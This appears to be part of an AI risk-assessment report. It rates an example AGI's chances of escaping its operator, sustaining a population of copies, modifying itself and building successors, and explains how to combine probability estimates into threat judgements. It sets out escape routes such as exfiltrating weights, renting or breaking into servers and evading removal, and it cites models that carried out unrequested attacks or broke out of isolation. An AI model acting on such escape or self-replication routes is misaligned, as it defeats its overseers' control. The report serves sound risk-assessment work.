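Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in about a third of its runs. If a copy lasted that long, succeeded that often and found one suitable server a day, R would be about 3.3 and the population would grow quickly. If it found one every two weeks, R would be about 0.24 and the population would soon disappear. The copy is equally skilled in both cases, so its success rate on a chosen target isn't enough to predict whether a population would last.

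Chance also matters while the population is small. If copies appear and disappear at constant average rates and R is above 1, the descendants of a single copy still die out with probability 1/R. With R at 2, that probability is 50% for one copy and about 0.1% for ten. The figure for ten assumes that defenders find each copy separately rather than by a method that works on all of them. Air and colleagues found that their copies differed in how they transferred and configured the software, which would make a common method harder to design.

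Later work supports METR's distinction. By 2026, models had become much better at making copies, but there is still little evidence about whether they could sustain a population. Keeping copies running was among the models' weakest areas in AISI's 2025 results. Air and colleagues ended their demonstration after three new copies, and no defender tried to remove any of them.

### Ratings for one copy and for a population

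The example system's specification doesn't fix how much hardware a copy needs, so both claims below assume a server with eight high-end GPUs. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two such GPUs at $5 to $8 an hour, or $20 to $32 for eight. The system can easily afford to run one copy for a month, at about $14,000 to $23,000. Running a hundred copies would use up $90,000 in less than two days.

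The system would therefore have to earn money or steal computing power. It could plausibly earn money, since many skilled professionals charge more than $32 an hour and the copies work without breaks. The copies would still need customers and a way to receive payment, which might require passing the identity checks that the models of 2025 failed. They could also break into servers, as Qwen did.

| Part | Making a copy | Sustaining a population |
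|---|---|---|
| Claim | If the example system tries, it gets a copy running outside its operator's control within 30 days in at least 50% of campaigns. Each campaign involves a different operator, with the security of a leading AI developer as of December 2026. The system can read its own weights and uses all 1,000 copies and the full budget. The new copy must work as well as the original and run for 24 hours without the operator's servers. | If the example system tries, at least 100 copies are running outside its operator's control after one year in at least 50% of campaigns. It starts with one such copy and $90,000, after the operator has shut down the original 1,000. From the first day, the operator, cloud companies and national cyber agencies know about the copy and try to remove it and its descendants. |
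| Likelihood | 60% (likely, 55–80%). | 30% (unlikely, 20–45%). |
| Confidence level | Low. | Low. |
| Basis | The assessor sees a 65% chance that the system gets its weights past the operator's security in enough campaigns and, if so, a 95% chance that it gets a copy running. The product is 62%. The specification lets the system rent servers, and installing software is ordinary professional work. The first figure is a judgement, because the commercial models in Air and colleagues' tests never had to move their own weights. | The assessor sees a 60% chance that the system at first gains computers faster than it loses them in enough campaigns. If so, there is a 50% chance that it stays ahead of a coordinated removal effort for the rest of the year. Both figures are judgements, because the published tests had no one removing copies. |
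| What would change it | Up: in authorised tests, a current model usually gets a dummy file as large as its weights past a leading developer's real defences. Down: developers limit outgoing data so tightly that the weights could not leave within 30 days. | Up: a current model's copies survive for a month on a closed test network while a skilled team tries to remove them. Down: cloud companies show that they can find and stop most unauthorised copies within a day. |

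The second claim starts with a copy already outside, so its 30% doesn't include the difficulty of getting out.

The first rating depends heavily on whether the system has read access to its weights, which the original specification left open. Without that access, the system would first have to break into the storage where its operator keeps them. Starting inside the operator's network would help, but a leading developer probably guards its weights more carefully than almost anything else it owns. The assessor would rate the claim without read access at about 35% (unlikely, 20–45%), also with low confidence.

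## Rating the ability to modify itself

A copy of the example system that escapes its operator starts out no more capable than the original, but it may improve. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that an escaped system could become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving itself. If a system can improve itself, a rating of its other abilities may soon be out of date.

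"Self-modification" can mean four different things, and each needs its own rating.

| Claim | What the system changes | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| It changes its instructions and tools | The prompts, programs and memory around the model | The weights |
| It changes its weights | The learned numbers inside the existing model | The model's design and the training method |
| It builds a successor | The design, the training data and the training itself | The pace of progress |
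| It sustains a loop | The speed at which each version produces the next | The supply of people and chips |

Evidence that a system can rewrite its tools doesn't establish that it can change its own weights or build a successor, because each step adds requirements. Rewriting a tool takes ordinary programming. Changing the weights also takes write access to them, and training data that improves one skill without damaging others. Building a successor takes a great deal of computing and good judgement about which experiments to run. Even a system that can do all this may improve less with each version. If its next version is 10% better, the one after that 5% better, and the gain keeps halving, the system can improve itself forever without becoming more than about 21% better than the original.

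A self-improvement loop could also begin before any system can build a successor on its own, if AI tools speed up human researchers enough. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and criticised the company's argument for missing this possibility.

### Changing instructions and tools

The idea of a self-rewriting program is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for today's AI agents, because the effect of a new tool depends on how the underlying model was trained and what task it faces. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

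Their system started with one simple coding agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed one new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then took a coding test and joined the archive if it could still edit code. The features the agents added included editing single lines instead of whole files, and trying a task several times and picking the best answer.

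| Test | Starting agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, run on o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The two Polyglot rows suggest how much of a gain can come from luck. The winner after 80 rounds won partly because it happened to do well on the test used to choose it, and its score fell from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full set. Most of the improvement remained, though, and the new software also helped models not used in the search. When the researchers had the original agent make all the modifications, progress soon tapered off, so the agents' improvements to themselves seem to have made later improvements easier.

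The experiment provides little evidence about the other three claims. The model weights never changed, and the agents could not alter the procedure that selected them. Early improvements were also easier because Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the first agent very little software. A run took about two weeks, and the agents it produced still fell short of the best proprietary ones.

Later systems have removed some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent using a measure based on all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may have excellent successors. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

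### Changing weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes a method that lets a model direct its own training. When the model receives new information, it writes a "self-edit", which can include training examples that restate the information and settings for the training run. A training program uses the self-edit to update the model's weights, and the updated model is tested. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for self-edits that led to good results. The researchers tested the method on learning new facts and on generalising from a few examples, and called it a promising step.

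In principle, a self-edit could be any program that changes the system. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, explains that in both studies the model could choose only the training data and the settings, while a fixed procedure designed by people updated it.

Self-modification could still become powerful. Clymer and colleagues describe one possible route, "recursive learning", in which a model writes training data, learns from it, gets better at writing such data, and repeats. They distinguish this from recursive software research, in which AI agents improve the algorithms themselves, and regard both as speculative. The published self-editing experiments show that a model can usefully change its own weights when an automatic test provides the reward. They are much weaker evidence about skills that can't be scored automatically.

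### Building a successor

No company has reported an AI system that develops a better model entirely by itself. The available evidence is about how much of the development work AI does at the companies that build it.

Anthropic's index of research automation gives the most detailed figures, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes its method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

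Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work and about 30,000 agents were active at any one time, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

Claude rated its own family's contribution, so the 26% needs an independent check, such as having outside researchers rate a sample of the tasks. Even an accurate figure would not mean that research had become 26% automatic in the sense that matters here. If the led tasks used to take 26% of everyone's working time and now took none, and all other work continued at the same speed, the same research would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The remaining work may also be the hardest to automate.

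In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes that as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

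OpenAI's AI research intern still depends on people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes several agents working in parallel on limited parts of a project while people decide what needs doing. It adds that OpenAI's workload figures measure how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Evidence on models' individual research skills is mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes developers' reports that models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Among the studies it cites, Si and colleagues found that AI-written research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, while Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both research judgement and execution.

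Some insiders expect this to change quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His forecast does not address whether that successor would then produce the next model any faster.

### Whether each version speeds up the next

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Amodei's essay called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. The same month, Fortune reported OpenAI's progress and a warning from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about the dangers.

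People disagree about such statements partly because they define "recursive self-improvement" differently. METR (2026) found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. Amodei's statement is clearly true in the weakest sense, but by Anthropic's own index it was false at the company in August in the fully autonomous sense.

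Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show that such a machine wouldn't necessarily cause one, because improvements may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them.

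In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × 0.065 × u > 1

Here, 1% more research effort raises algorithmic efficiency (capability per unit of training compute) by r%. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and one more ECI point raises research effort by u%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if u is above about 15.

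One estimate of u comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was current, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

A loop below the threshold fades out, but it can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% per point, each 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, which leads to another of about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of more than 2%.

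The 9% estimate of u could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that AI sped up the staff's work by about 1.55 times, which would make u only about 3%. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled during the last four, u has recently been 19%. The value of r is also uncertain. One published estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the estimate of u.

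In August, Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Published figures for the company vary widely because they measure different things.

| Measure at Anthropic | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | About 8 times |
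| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Growth rate of the capability index since October 2025, compared with before (METR) | 1.9 times |
| Speed of research, compared with having no AI (Anthropic, August 2026) | Less than 2 times |
| Speed of staff's work with Mythos Preview (Redwood Research) | About 1.55 times |

The sceptics' best argument is that the figures are smaller for measures closer to finished research. Writing eight times as much code doesn't produce eight times as many discoveries if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside final training runs. AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If training a model consists of two processes with equal costs, and AI makes one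 of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls to 55% of what it was, an improvement of 1.8 times. No further progress on that process alone can bring the improvement to 2.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's agents to robots that help harvest apples but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. On this view, a burst of AI discoveries can end when the easy improvements run out. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

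The best counterargument is that the feedback is growing stronger, so measurements of the past two years may understate it. The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Mythos Preview made a better choice than the human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Chips are scarce, so OpenAI probably would not use them this way if the agents contributed little. The faster growth that METR found in Anthropic's capability index is the closest thing to a measurement of the feedback loop's output, although it may overstate the real gain.

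A self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by autumn 2026, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that one won't begin later. METR's researchers, two of whom worked on the model, call its calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Such an acceleration might be limited to skills that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. That limit would be only partly reassuring, because for many kinds of cyberattack a computer can also check whether the attack worked. A system's hacking could therefore improve quickly even if its judgement did not.

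### Why testing is so hard

Testers can finish a test of hacking or copying within a day and repeat it. Developing a leading model takes months and much of a company's staff and computing, so nobody will do it twelve times to estimate a success rate. There is also no control group, because no company runs a duplicate laboratory without AI to measure how much AI speeds up the work.

Smaller tests, such as having agents develop small models from start to finish, cost less but may be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training has grown by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. A discovery that matters at full size might therefore look minor in a small test. Tests of single research skills soon become too easy. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced about 20% of the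 published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later.

This leaves internal records, which the developers control. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the public evidence as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. METR's review of Anthropic's February report found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative. A single answer can matter in a small sample, and METR recommended a larger one.

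Developers could publish much better evidence without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they split research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of staff and computing, but it would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Clymer and colleagues also suggest comparing how much a laboratory would lose by giving up its AI agents with how much it would lose by laying off half its engineers and researchers.

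### Ratings for the four claims

The example system's specification does not define what the system may change about itself, so in the claims below it has access to its own software or weights as needed. Each copy has a server with eight high-end graphics processors, as in the replication ratings.

| Part | Changing instructions and tools | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If the example system tries, it rewrites its instructions and tools within 30 days so that its copies fail at least 10% fewer tasks, in at least 50% of attempts. Each attempt covers a different field of computer work and uses new tasks, half of which the original copies fail. The weights and the computing used per task stay the same. | If the example system tries, it trains its weights further within 30 days so that its copies fail at least 10% fewer tasks, in at least 50% of attempts. Each attempt covers a different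 field and uses new tasks, half of which the original copies fail. The software and the computing used per task stay the same, and failures in other fields rise by no more than 2%. |
| Likelihood | 85% (very likely, 80–95%). | 70% (likely, 55–80%). |
| Confidence level | Moderate. | Low. |
| Basis | The assessor sees a 95% chance that the software leaves enough room for improvement and, if so, a 90% chance that the copies find it. The Darwin Gödel Machine cut failures by 38% on one benchmark and 19% on another with a much weaker model, but it started from very simple software and could use more computing per task. | The assessor sees an 85% chance that the training helps enough and, if so, an 85% chance that it does little damage elsewhere. Further training is ordinary professional work, but the published self-editing experiments used fixed training procedures. Servers busy with training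 cannot run copies. |
| What would change it | Up: a current model makes gains of this size on its developer's best agent software. Down: such gains usually disappear on new tasks. | Up: a leading model improves its own weights in several fields without human help. Down: its self-written data stops helping after a few rounds. |

Building a successor takes far more computing than the system can buy. At the rental prices used for the replication ratings, $100,000 pays for one eight-processor server for 130 to 210 days. The next two claims therefore assume that the operator supplies the computing. Each requires a gain of five ECI points, or roughly one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Based on figures from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms would have to become about 2.2 times as efficient to produce that gain without more computing for training. At the recent pace of tripling every year,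 that would take about eight months.

| Part | Building a successor | Sustaining a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If the example system tries, it designs and trains a new model within a year that scores at least five ECI points higher than itself, in at least 50% of attempts. Each attempt takes place at a different leading developer, which supplies its data, its training software and as much computing as it used to develop the example system. The final training run uses no more computing than the example system's did. No person contributes to the research. | If the example system tries, it starts a series of three successors within three years, each at least five ECI points above the version before, in at least 50% of attempts. The second and third each take at most three-quarters as long as the one before. Each successor takes over the research. The developer supplies the same resources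 every year as for building one successor, and no person contributes to the research. |
| Likelihood | 50% (roughly even chance, 45–55%). | 15% (very unlikely, 5–20%). |
| Confidence level | Low. | Low. |
| Basis | The assessor sees a 70% chance that the copies coordinate well enough over a year and, if so, a 70% chance that they choose the right experiments. The product is 49%. The copies work as many hours in a year as about 4,400 people, but they may share the same mistaken ideas. | The assessor sees a 50% chance that the system can build the first successor and, if so, a 30% chance that the others follow quickly enough. The second figure is low because the supply of computing does not grow, and improvements may become harder to find. |
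| What would change it | Up: agents develop a competitive mid-sized model without human help. Down: independent researchers usually reject the conclusions that agents draw from their own experiments. | Up: independent measurements put the gain in research effort well above 15% per ECI point for several models in a row. Down: doubling the number of AI agents without adding computing barely speeds up research. |

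The 30% in the last entry depends mainly on the extent to which better research can make up for a fixed supply of chips. A developer could learn something about this within weeks by giving some research teams many more agents but no extra computing power for experiments, and comparing their progress with that of other teams.

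## From separate ratings to a threat judgement

Every rating so far starts with the words "if the example system tries". People deciding how to respond to such a system also want to know whether it would try, whether it would get the chance, and how much damage would follow. Combining these into one judgement takes arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

### Capability and intent

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer, writing about the arms race, proposed that states perceive threat as the product of two estimates:

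threat = capability × intent

Because the formula multiplies its two factors, the threat is zero if either is zero. A neighbour with a large army and no wish to attack is no threat, and neither is a hostile neighbour without an army. Analysts often add opportunity as a third factor.

The formula is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how to rate a model's intent. Training gives a model inclinations that its developer didn't choose and that can vary greatly between settings. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never attacked the systems around one hacking test, but it carried out unrequested attacks in a separate simulation. Someone who stole the weights could also retrain the model to change its inclinations. Military planners have long made a similar point about states, which can change their intentions overnight but need years to build an army. On this view, an assessor should rate only capability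 and assume the worst about intent.

A rating based on capability alone treats every capable system as an equal threat. A police force that used the same reasoning would have to treat a locksmith like a burglar with the same tools. Several current models can already take over simulated company networks, so a government couldn't use such a rating to decide which of them to restrict first.

"Intent" is also too narrow. A system could cause harm by malfunctioning, without any goal that resembles hostility, and Singer's formula would put that threat at zero. "Propensity" covers both malfunction and hostile goals. When people misuse a system, their intent matters as well, and assessors have far more experience estimating the number and aims of criminals than the propensity of an AI system.

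### Working from deployment conditions

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, think researchers understand too little about how capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control, so they propose working from three conditions that people can set instead. The deployment context is the task and the environment in which the system does it. Affordances are the resources and opportunities available to the system, and permissions are what it is authorised to do with them. For the example system, internet access and the $100,000 are affordances, while a rule that a person must approve every payment would limit its permissions.

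An operator would check whether the setting is high-stakes, such as a power grid or a military system, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The operator would then remove affordances the task doesn't need and restrict permissions to the minimum. The operator can do all this without knowing the system's goals, which is a major practical advantage.

Restrictions only work if the system can't get round them, though. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. An assessor therefore still needs a rating of hacking ability to judge whether a restriction will hold. Stix and colleagues partly recognise this, warning that advanced systems might acquire further access by themselves or manipulate people into granting it. They also give no probabilities for particular scenarios, so their proposal is better suited to reducing a threat than to rating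 one.

Stix and colleagues offer a way to describe the harm from loss of control. They rated 12 scenarios from the literature on how badly they affect people and how hard they are to stop. They call minor, containable events "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. A threat judgement has to specify which of these it is about, because their probabilities could differ enormously.

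### Required steps and alternative routes

Suppose an attack needs three steps, which an assessor rates at 90%, 70% and 40%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 25%. If they aren't, it could be anything from 0% to 40%.

An example with 100 equally likely futures shows why. The first step fails in 10 of them, the second in 30 and the third in 60. If no two steps fail in the same future, the failures account for all 100 futures and the attack never succeeds. If the first two steps fail only in futures where the third also fails, the attack succeeds in the other 40.

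When an attacker has alternative routes, only one needs to work. If two routes each have a 30% chance of working and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. That chance falls to 30% if they always succeed or fail together, and rises to 60% if they never both succeed.

| | Ratings | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three required steps | 90%, 70%, 40% | 25% | 0% | 40% |
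| Two alternative routes | 30%, 30% | 51% | 30% | 60% |

In general, for n required steps with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all succeed lies between

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and min(p₁, …, pₙ)

and for alternative routes, the chance that at least one succeeds lies between

max(p₁, …, pₙ) and min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

These bounds need no assumption about dependence, so an assessor who knows nothing about it can still report them.

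### Why an AGI's capabilities go together

For an AGI, it is usually a mistake to treat the steps as independent. Breaking into a server, installing software on it and avoiding detection all draw on the same planning and coding skills, and all copies of the system share the same weights. An assessor who has underestimated the system at one step has probably underestimated it at the others. The correlation is strong enough to change the results a great deal, although one skill can lag years behind another.

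Suppose an assessor thinks a system is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of success at each step, or weak, with a 30% chance. The average chance per step is then 60%. Multiplying that average across three required steps gives 22%, but the chance of completing all three is actually 38%, because a strong system does so 73% of the time and a weak one 3% of the time. If the system instead needs only one of two routes to work, each with the same odds as a step, treating the routes as independent overestimates its chance of success. It gives 84% rather than 75%, because the second route is less likely to work when the first has failed.

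The error grows with the length of the chain. With ten required steps, multiplication gives 0.6% when the true figure is 17%, about 29 times as high. Someone who wants a threat to look negligible can nearly always do so by dividing the story into enough steps. An assessor can also lower the estimate by accident, by rating each of ten steps at 90% because that sounds high and ending up with 35% overall. Leaving a claim undivided doesn't solve the problem, because people then tend to forget how many things have to go right.

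A better remedy is to rate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. In the first example, the second step might then rise from 70% to 75% and the third from 40% to 55%, because a system that got that far is probably strong. The product rises from 25% to 37%. Multiplying these ratings is exact however the steps depend on each other, provided that the assessor has really thought about each condition.

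Omitted routes are harder to deal with. A chain describes one way of reaching a result, and a capable system may find another, such as breaking into servers instead of renting them. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 41%, but an assessor who thought of only one would report 10%. The probability of a single chain is therefore best read as a lower bound on the probability of the result.

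### A worked judgement for the example system

One threat is that the example system escapes its operator and has at least 100 copies running a year later. The earlier ratings were 60% for escaping if it can read its own weights, 35% for escaping if it can't, and 30% for sustaining a population.

Multiplying these ratings directly would be a mistake, because each is the probability that the system succeeds in at least half of its attempts, not the probability that one attempt succeeds. To convert them, the assessor has to guess the average success rate if the claim is true and if it is false. With guesses of 80% and 15%, the 60% rating for escaping with read access becomes a 54% chance that a single attempt succeeds (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.15). The same calculation gives 38% for escaping without read access and about 35% for sustaining a population.

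Suppose operators give such a system read access half of the time. The chance of escape, if it tries, is then 46%, and the chance of both escape and a lasting population is about 16%. Counting only the route with read access would lower the second figure to 9%. The 16% is calculated as if escape and survival were independent. It is probably too low, because a system that can get past a leading developer's security is likely to be good at evading removal too. Without assuming independence, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0% to 35%.

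The remaining factor is the probability that the system tries, and there is hardly any evidence about it. An assessor can leave this probability unspecified and show how the result depends on it.

| Chance that the system tries | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 8% |

Two people who accept every capability rating could still disagree about this threat by a factor of 50. Presenting the judgement in this form shows that disagreement without inventing a propensity or treating it as irrelevant. Confidence in the figures is low because confidence in each capability rating was already low.

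### Seven components at 99.3%

The same arithmetic applies when developers argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to cause serious cyber harm. They express confidence as the probability that a claim is true, which intelligence analysts would call a likelihood.

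Developers can test a model on known kinds of attack, but not on kinds that nobody has invented yet, so the template relies on monitoring to detect new ones. It argues that no new kind of attack has ever cost more than $1 billion in the week after its detection, and that the developer could detect one and take the model offline within seven days.

Barrett and colleagues divided the seven-day claim into seven components. Three are evidence that the developer can detect a new attack within a day, revise its safety case within five more days, and shut down the model within one more day. Three are assumptions that this evidence applies to real conditions, for instance that executives who followed the shutdown procedure in a drill would also follow it when it costs them money. The last is the assumption that the three stages together are enough.

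To be 95% sure of the whole claim, a developer needs to be about 99.3% sure of each of the seven components, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, the product was only 17%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% on such questions, and the claim was only a small part of one safety case.

They also used a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%, so each component again needs about 99.3%. This is the lower bound for required steps given above. Barrett and colleagues describe it as assuming independence, but it holds for any kind of dependence. The requirement could be looser than they suggest, because if one underlying problem would make all seven components fail together, 95% on each would be enough. Some overlap is likely, since one understaffed team might handle detection, revision and shutdown.

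Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because each extra uncertain component lowers the total. A careful safety case can therefore score worse than one that leaves out its assumptions. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues recommend using the figures mainly for comparisons. In their example, settling a doubt about detection would raise the total from 17% to 25%, while settling one about shutdown would raise it only to 20%, so the developer should probably look into detection first. They also suggest replacing a claim such as "there is no unacceptable risk" with a weaker one that is easier to support, such as "the probability of damage above $1 billion is at most 2%".

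### Language models as stand-in experts

Barrett and colleagues had no human experts to supply probabilities, so they built a panel from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the copies 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, received a summary of the panel's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. In the final figure, they gave more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds.

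They tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning that events it rated at, for example, 30% happened closer to 30% of the time. This is encouraging but limited evidence. The panel gave less extreme answers than the humans, and a forecaster who gives every question the same average probability can be well calibrated without being useful. The test questions were also not about AI safety, and nobody can yet check the panel's answers to the AI safety questions.

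Those answers look rather uniform. Barrett and colleagues asked about eight possible flaws in the safety case, and the panel rated seven of them between 62% and 73%. It rated the eighth, that a model might scheme to hide its abilities, at only 19%. Perhaps the seven flaws are about equally likely, but the panelists are copies of one model, with the same knowledge despite their different job titles, and a model that tends to answer "probably" would produce the same pattern.

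The panel's answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points across ten runs. This shows that the method is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate. The variation is also too large for a safety case that depends on distinguishing 99.3% from 95%.

### From a scenario to an annual loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go further and estimate harm in dollars. Most of them work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and Steve Barrett also led the safety-case study. They developed their six-step method to model the risk from criminals who use AI in cyberattacks.

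The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities, so the assessment covers only a small set that history and expert advice suggest are important. In one, a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Next they divide the scenario into factors: how many groups attack, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. They break down the chance of success by each step of the attack. They leave out steps that an attacker could skip and try not to count the same cause of failure twice.

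In the third step, they estimate every factor for attackers who don't use AI, mostly from past incidents, and an expert reviews the estimates. To test the review, they altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and warned the expert that some might be false. He objected to all three, which the team took as a sign that the process works. But they had raised one of them from 50% to 85%, and he called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. The test is only modest reassurance, because it used a single reviewer who had been told to look for errors and who still described a 35-point distortion mildly.

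The fourth step is to pick a benchmark as an indicator of how much AI could help with each factor. In the fifth, experts estimate that help. They imagine a model that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder, and estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a given step of the attack. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models as estimators. The models' estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, but this doesn't show which group was right.

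Finally, a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, calculates the annual damage, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible losses, from which the team can state, for example, the probability that annual damage exceeds $1 billion. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the factors combine:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
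| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $60 million |

The damage rises sixfold even though no single factor more than doubles. Doubling the success rate alone raises the damage only to $20 million, so an assessment based only on that rate would have missed four-fifths of the increase.

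Each draw uses one expert's answers throughout, which preserves the link between them, since an expert who thinks AI helps a lot with one step often thinks the same about the others. The model doesn't link success rates to the number of criminals, though higher success rates would presumably attract more of them. It also gives no weight to routes that nobody listed. Both omissions will tend to make the estimates too low. For an AGI, the events that matter most are rare ones that do most of the damage. Murray and colleagues say that the method probably underestimates total risk in such cases, and they would model those events separately.

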